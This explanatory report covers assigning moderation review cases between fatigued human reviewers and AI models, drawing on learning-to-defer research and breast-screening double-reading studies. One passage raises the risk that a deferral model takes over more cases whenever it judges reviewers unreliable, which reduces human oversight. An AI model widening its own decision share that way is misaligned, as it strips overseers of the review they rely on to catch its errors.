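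Changing the pay may not be enough to stop batching. *One at a Time?* (Hathaway, Kagan and Jones, 2026) reports experiments in which 94% of healthcare workers and 73% of physicians chose to batch patients even when this reduced their own payoff. The researchers think changing how the software assigns patients is more promising. For a review queue, the simplest version is a screen that shows one case and no list.

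### Hardest first, batched or mixed

If the software chooses the cases, the designer still has to decide their order. Taking the shortest cases first minimises the average wait. With ten one-minute cases and one that takes 20 minutes, cases are finished after an average of 7.7 minutes if the long one goes last and 25 if it goes first. Over a whole shift, though, this order leaves the hardest cases to people who have been working longest, who may by then want more evidence before they flag anything.

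Putting the hardest cases first gives them to people who have just started work. Mammogram readers were most inclined to recall women at the beginning of the day, and that tendency would suit a category where misses do serious harm. The drawback is that almost all the cases at the end of the shift are harmless, so reviewers will come to expect nothing harmful. When cases arrive all day, new hard ones also keep moving ahead of the easy ones, so the software needs to limit how long any case can wait. Difficulty is also different from urgency, since a blatant request for help with a bomb is easy to judge but should not wait behind a subtle question about tax fraud.

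Batching cases by type could save time through repetition, without reviewers having to search for similar cases. In radiology the savings from repetition were only about 1%, or three seconds on a five-minute case, though they could be larger where each type of case has its own long rulebook. But a run of similar cases may influence the next judgment, as happened with the food-safety inspectors. Batching by score is riskier still, because reviewers have good reason to skim a list of cases already tagged normal. PRAIM's software had a tab that showed only such examinations, one after another, for faster reading.

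A random mix within each level of urgency avoids most of these problems. It spreads the bad cases and the difficult ones evenly over the day, and reviewers cannot tell which cases are part of the recheck sample. No study described here compares the accuracy of the four orders in a working queue, so this preference rests on reasoning and evidence from related tasks. A team could easily test the orders by having the software give each half of its reviewers the same kinds of cases in a different order, as in the English trial that reversed the second reader's order. This would add no reading time.

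## Sending uncertain cases to a fresh reviewer: simulations and second reading

Triage picks out the cases that need a person, but the next free reviewer may be at the end of a long stretch of work. Learning to defer, a branch of machine learning, could help decide who gets the case. It trains a model to choose which cases to settle itself and which to hand to a person. The basic rule gives a case to the person if they are at least as likely as the model to judge it correctly. The model's coverage is the share of cases it settles alone.

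Most methods treat the person's accuracy as fixed. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, let it depend on the time t, so a case x goes to the person when

P<sub>t</sub>(person correct | x) ≥ P(model correct | x)

Suppose a model judges a certain kind of borderline answer correctly 86% of the time, while a reviewer does so 92% of the time in the morning and 80% late in the afternoon. These answers should go to the reviewer in the morning and stay with the model late in the afternoon. Over 100 such answers in each period, either the reviewer or the model alone would get 172 right, while switching between them would get 178 right. If the reviewer's accuracy fell only to 88%, every answer should go to the reviewer, and tracking fatigue would change nothing.

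Comparing accuracy doesn't work when bad cases are rare. If 1% of cases are bad, a model that approves everything is right 99% of the time, while a reviewer who catches 85% of bad cases and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones is right about 90% of the time, so the rule would never send that reviewer anything. A real queue needs a rule based on the expected harm from errors, as the two triage thresholds were.

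### FALCON: planning around a tiring reviewer

If each decision tires the reviewer, the software also has to account for the effect on later cases. Suppose the reviewer is 92% accurate and the model is 86% accurate. Sending a case to the reviewer then gains six percentage points on that case. But if the extra work lowers the reviewer's accuracy by 0.2 points on each of their next 40 cases, the total loss is eight points, and it would have been better to leave the case with the model.

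FALCON, a system that Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) describe in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, learns to make this trade-off. A counter goes up by one whenever the simulated reviewer decides a case and stays the same when the model does. The reviewer's accuracy depends on the counter, n, in two phases:

- Warm-up, until n reaches n₁: accuracy = start + (peak − start) × (n/n₁)²
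- Decline, after that: accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e<sup>k(n − n₂)</sup>)

Here n₂ is the midpoint of the decline and k sets its steepness. One example curve, for a session of 200 cases, rises from 90% to 100% over the first ten decisions. It is still at 98% after 50 decisions, but falls to 85% after 75 and 72% after 100.

Zhang and colleagues trained FALCON by reinforcement learning. The system tried different ways of dividing simulated sessions and received a reward for each correct final answer. They also restricted the share of cases the person decided. For a coverage of about 40%, that share had to stay between 55% and 65%, and a penalty grew during training whenever it fell outside that range.

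On four collections of images, including photographs of objects and slides of colon tissue, FALCON was 0.9 to 3.0 points more accurate than the best method that ignored fatigue. These figures average over all levels of coverage. On the object photographs, which the model alone classified with 65% accuracy, Zhang and colleagues also tested three kinds of simulated reviewer without retraining the system for each:

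| Simulated reviewer | FALCON | Best method that ignores fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy stays above 80% | 79.7% | 77.3% |
| Accuracy declines gradually | 76.2% | 71.6% |
| Accuracy falls from over 90% to under 50% within 80 decisions | 71.7% | 67.5% |

With the steady reviewer, dividing the work was no better than giving it all to the more accurate of the two. The case for sharing work according to fatigue therefore depends on a large decline in performance. Norwegian radiologists' hit rate fell by only six points over almost 300 mammograms, and neither the airport nor the breast-screening records show a decline like the one in the third row.

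Zhang and colleagues also ran a simulation using a curve from an older study of mammogram reading, in which the hit rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON again did best. But software generated the individual answers, so only the curve came from radiologists. In the much larger English records, detection did not fall significantly over 200 mammograms.

The simulation leaves out breaks. The counter never goes down during a session, so a lunch break does not reduce a reviewer's simulated fatigue. FALCON can learn who should take the next case, but it cannot compare break schedules. The simulation also assumes that every case is equally tiring, and that a reviewer is as likely to get an easy case wrong as a hard one.

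### EDA-L2D: learning from the reviewer's record

Mou and colleagues' system, EDA-L2D, assigns cases without assuming a particular fatigue curve. It uses a recurrent network, a neural network that carries information from one case to the next. To assign each case, the network uses the case itself and whether the reviewer got their most recent one right.

The researchers based their simulated reviewers on three of 2,571 online workers who had each labelled 200 small photographs. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another had a brief lapse and recovered, and the third declined more gently. Compared with ordinary learning to defer, EDA-L2D raised the combined accuracy of person and model by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 points.

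Only 18 of the 2,571 workers lost more than ten points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their session, and the researchers picked their three workers from those 18. The one with the largest gain had also failed the attention checks. The benefit would probably be much smaller for a typical worker.

When Mou and colleagues replayed the three people's actual answers instead of simulated ones, the gains were similar (3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points), although the smallest could be due to chance. This shows that the method still works when people find some images harder than others. However, the accuracy curves used in training came from the same 200 answers, so the system had in effect already learned when each person would lapse. An employer can't know this about a new reviewer.

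Removing all information about whether the person had been right reduced the gain by at most 0.4 points, so most of the gain came from learning when in the session each person tended to do badly rather than from reacting to recent mistakes. A simpler version with a separate rule for each position in the session did about as well. If a team's decline is that regular, a fixed schedule may achieve most of the recurrent network's gain. Feedback helped more when the simulated person departed from the usual pattern, but even during an unexpected 15-point drop it added only 0.2 to 0.6 points.

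To test EDA-L2D on chest X-rays, Mou and colleagues took the weekly pattern of fatigue from a study of trainee radiologists' reports and scaled it to the accuracies of three real radiologists. The resulting drift was too small to change who should take a case, so they exaggerated it. With the exaggerated drift, EDA-L2D raised the combined score from 0.79 to 0.84 in one group and from 0.77 to 0.81 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Mou and colleagues describe the exaggerated curves as a stress test, not an estimate of how real radiologists perform. Neither they nor Zhang and colleagues have tried their systems in a live queue.

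### When nobody can see the reviewer recover

EDA-L2D gets feedback on a reviewer's accuracy only from the cases it sends them. If a reviewer makes several mistakes after lunch, the system may stop sending them cases. By four o'clock they may have recovered, but the latest result on record is still a mistake. A system that rarely defers can therefore keep treating a rested reviewer as tired.

One remedy is to send an occasional case to someone who does not look like the best choice. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for teams whose members come and go. The system usually picks the option with the highest score, but in a small share of cases it picks at random from the available team members and its own possible answers. It gets feedback only on whether the chosen option was right. Dang and colleagues prove that the gap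 between the system's average loss and that of the best fixed rule in hindsight shrinks towards zero. The general guarantee improves slowly, since halving the limit on this gap takes eight times as many cases.

Experimenting with live cases is hard to justify when a mistake could help someone make a weapon. Seeded test cases are safer because the team already knows the answers, but one day of perfect results on them is weak evidence that a reviewer is fresh. If one case in 50 is a test, a reviewer who decides 160 cases a day sees only about three. Someone with 92% accuracy will get all three right on 78% of days, and someone with 80% accuracy will do so on 51%.

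The simulations also give the system feedback that most queues lack. In the main image test, the system immediately received data on whether the person was right about each image it sent them.

### Accuracy logs and surveillance

A system that tracks each reviewer's accuracy needs a running record of their mistakes. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use such records to monitor individual workers, and want them used only to decide who gets a case. Content moderators already complain of constant monitoring, so a promise in the software's documentation to limit how the records are used may not reassure them much.

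Like the rechecks of cervical slides, the records are a poor basis for judging individuals. At three seeds a day, two equally good reviewers could easily score ten points apart over a month, so a manager who ranked them would mostly be rewarding luck.

If reviewers are paid per decision, software that sends fewer cases to a tired person cuts their income, which gives them a reason to hide their tiredness. Paying by the hour removes that problem. A team could also keep individual scores inside the routing software, delete them after a few weeks and show managers only team averages. Recording the time since each person's last break is less intrusive than recording their errors, and in many queues it may be nearly as useful.

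Another risk is that the model takes over more cases whenever it rates the reviewer as unreliable. This reduces human oversight and does harm if the model is wrong. Mou and colleagues say experts should be able to override the system. If a company requires human review because it does not trust software with the final decision, the case cannot go back to the model. It has to wait until the reviewer has rested or go to somebody else.

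### Choosing among several people

FALCON and EDA-L2D choose between one person and one model, but most queues have several reviewers. If the software sent each case to the person most likely to be right, the best reviewer might get nearly all of them. Workload-limited methods prevent this by giving each person a maximum number of cases or a fixed share.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) tested one such method on bank account applications, with nine simulated fraud analysts and a model. The method first estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about each application. It can learn this from ordinary work records, in which only one analyst has judged each case. It then assigns a whole batch at once, such as a day's cases, to keep the total cost of errors low without exceeding anyone's workload limit.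 In the main version, a missed fraud cost about 17.5 times as much as a wrongly rejected customer. The method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average.

Alves and colleagues trained their model on every kind of case instead of specialising it in the ones it would decide itself. A specialised model may do badly when several reviewers are off sick and it has to take their cases. Their method limits the amount of work, but it treats each analyst's skill as constant and so does not account for tiredness.

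When cases arrive one at a time, the software can put a price on each person's time. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that the best assignment under fixed shares always has this form: give the case to the person with the highest value of

expected accuracy on this case − price of that person's time

For example, a specialist might be 95% accurate on chemistry questions and 93% on spam, while a colleague is 80% accurate on chemistry and 92% on spam. If the software subtracts five points from the specialist's scores to save their time, and none from the colleague's, the chemistry question goes to the specialist, by 90 to 80, and the spam goes to the colleague, by 92 to 88. The software subtracts more points when a person has received more than their share of cases and fewer when they have received less. Everyone therefore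 keeps getting some cases, which also helps to show whether a reviewer has recovered. Wu and colleagues found that this approach beat random assignment with the same shares, including in a test that paired a human labeller with a model.

A team could add freshness to this rule without training a neural network. The software would start with each person's long-run skill in the category and subtract something for the time since their last break. Suppose it subtracts half a point for every ten minutes, an assumed figure, and that everyone's time has the same price:

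| Reviewer | Skill with chemistry answers | Minutes since break | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 93% | 70 | 89.5 |
| Experienced colleague | 88% | 30 | 86.5 |
| Generalist, just back | 84% | 0 | 84.0 |

The specialist gets the case. The rested generalist would come first only if the deduction were three times as large. Skill can matter more than freshness in real records too, since baggage screeners' hit rates differed far more from person to person than they fell within 20-minute sessions.

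Recent test results should change a reviewer's long-run score only slightly, because there are so few of them. If the specialist has caught 186 of 200 chemistry seeds and then misses one of today's three, their record drops from 93% to 92.6%. Two misses in one day could still prompt the software to offer a break.

A fresh reviewer also has to be available. If people take ten minutes off after every 50 minutes of review, a team of 11 has about nine at their desks at a time, and somebody returns every five or six minutes. If each person started every stretch with two uncertain cases, the team could handle 176 a day this way, or 15% of a queue of 1,200. But mammogram readers recalled more women after a break without clearly finding more cancers, so this might mainly produce more blocks.

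### What a second reader adds

When an uncertain case goes to a fresh colleague, the new reviewer is better rested, but also brings a second opinion and may be more skilled. Breast screening, which uses two readers, provides evidence about the value of a second opinion.

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) reports on 99,013 screening examinations in the Netherlands in which neither reader knew the other's decision. The first readers found 616 cancers. The second readers recalled another 612 women, 82 of whom had cancer, which raised the number of cancers found by 13%. The other 530 were false alarms, about six and a half for each extra cancer.

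The first readers had passed all 82 of those women as healthy. If they had sent on only the cases they felt unsure about, a second reader would have seen at most some of these cancers. A review queue that relies on reviewers to escalate their doubts can likewise miss mistakes that reviewers feel sure about, and random rechecks of approvals can reveal them.

A second opinion is worth less if the second person copies the first. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used records of 1,119,191 women from the trial that reversed the order of cases. It compared breast screening readings in England where the second reader could see the first reader's decision with those where the software hid it. Among women attending for the first time, the second reader agreed with a decision to recall in 74.7% of cases when it was visible and 69.8% when it was hidden.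 When the first reader had not recalled the woman, seeing the decision made no difference.

The effect on patients depends on what happens when readers disagree. In England, the case goes to a further review, known as arbitration. A second reader who copies a mistaken recall prevents that review, so the woman has unnecessary tests. An earlier Dutch study, which Cooper and colleagues summarise, covered a programme that recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed. There, hiding the decision produced more recalls:

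| | First decision visible | First decision hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, hit rate | 75.5% | 83.1% |
| Netherlands, false alarms | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| England, hit rate | 82.6% | 82.4% |
| England, false alarms | 3.3% | 3.1% |

A team could hide the first decision from the second reviewer. It could then block whenever either reviewer objects if it wants to catch more bad cases, or send disagreements to arbitration if it mainly wants fewer wrongful blocks.

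Most screening centres in the English comparison used one arrangement for nearly all their readings, so it was not a randomised trial. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader could not see their decision (5.1% against 5.3%). First readers had no earlier decision to copy, so the centres probably differed in other ways. However, at the six centres that used both arrangements, recalls were also lower when the first reader's decision was hidden.

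### The work of settling disagreements

Independent judgments produce more disagreements, and somebody has to resolve them. de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, studied 83,265 cases at a Scottish centre where second readers could look at the first opinion. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. A pair of readers with a kappa of 0.4 sent 36 more cases per 1,000 to arbitration than a pair with 0.8. In a queue of 1,200 cases a day, that would be 43 extra cases, or about three and a half hours of work at five minutes each.

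Second readers agreed more often with first readers who had more experience than they did, and less often with those who had less. If agreement only reflected accuracy, more experience on either side should have raised it, so de Vries and colleagues have some reason to think junior readers followed senior ones. They found no link between agreement and cancer detection, but with 81 pairs of readers, some with little more than 100 cases, they could easily have missed one. They also couldn't tell from their records which readers had looked at the first opinion.

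Teams with many new reviewers are likely to need more arbitration. *Double reporting with arbitration in the symptomatic setting* (Sewell, McNeil and Savaridas, 2024) compared two years at a hospital service in Dundee. Readers disagreed on 36 of 4,654 mammograms in a year with an experienced team, and on 92 of 3,738 in a later year with less experienced readers. The disagreement rate more than tripled, though the years may have differed in other ways.

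Arbitration can also cover cases on which both readers agree. According to Frost, Dalgleish and colleagues in *Arbitration/consensus meeting, is it worth it?*, staff at a hospital in Bath met weekly to review proposed recalls, even when both readers agreed. The staff discussed 395 patients and decided 183 needed no further tests. Of the 212 they recalled, 51 had cancer. Cancelling almost half of the proposed recalls saves a lot of work, provided few of those 183 patients had cancer.

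### Is freshness what helps?

None of these studies tested whether the second reader or arbiter was rested. The best evidence on whether freshness matters comes from the English trial of opposite reading orders, where giving the end of the first reader's list to a fresh second reader did not increase the number of cancers found. This suggests that a second reading helps mainly because a different person looks, rather than because that person is fresher, but the batches were short and the result might differ after three hours of review.

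Expertise is harder to separate from independence. The arbiters at the Scottish centre needed at least two years' experience and saw both earlier opinions and the images. When arbitration improves decisions, the cause could be their skill, the extra information, the time they spend on a difficult case or the third vote.

A review team could separate these effects by planting uncertain cases with known answers and randomly choosing who gives the second judgment:

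- a colleague of similar skill in the middle of a long stretch
- a colleague of similar skill who has just had a break
- a specialist in the middle of a long stretch
- the original reviewer, after a break

All of them should get the same time per case, and the colleagues and specialists should not see the first decision. Comparing the two colleagues measures the effect of rest, and comparing the specialist with the colleague who is mid-stretch measures the effect of expertise. The original reviewer's second attempt shows how much rest helps without an independent opinion, though the reviewer may remember the first answer and repeat it.

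The team would need about 200 bad cases for each of the four arrangements to detect a rise in the hit rate from 80% to 90%, and about 900 for each to detect a rise to 85%. Until somebody runs such a test, a team choosing between an independent specialist and a rested generalist for a doubtful case should usually choose the specialist, and let them take a break first if the case can wait.
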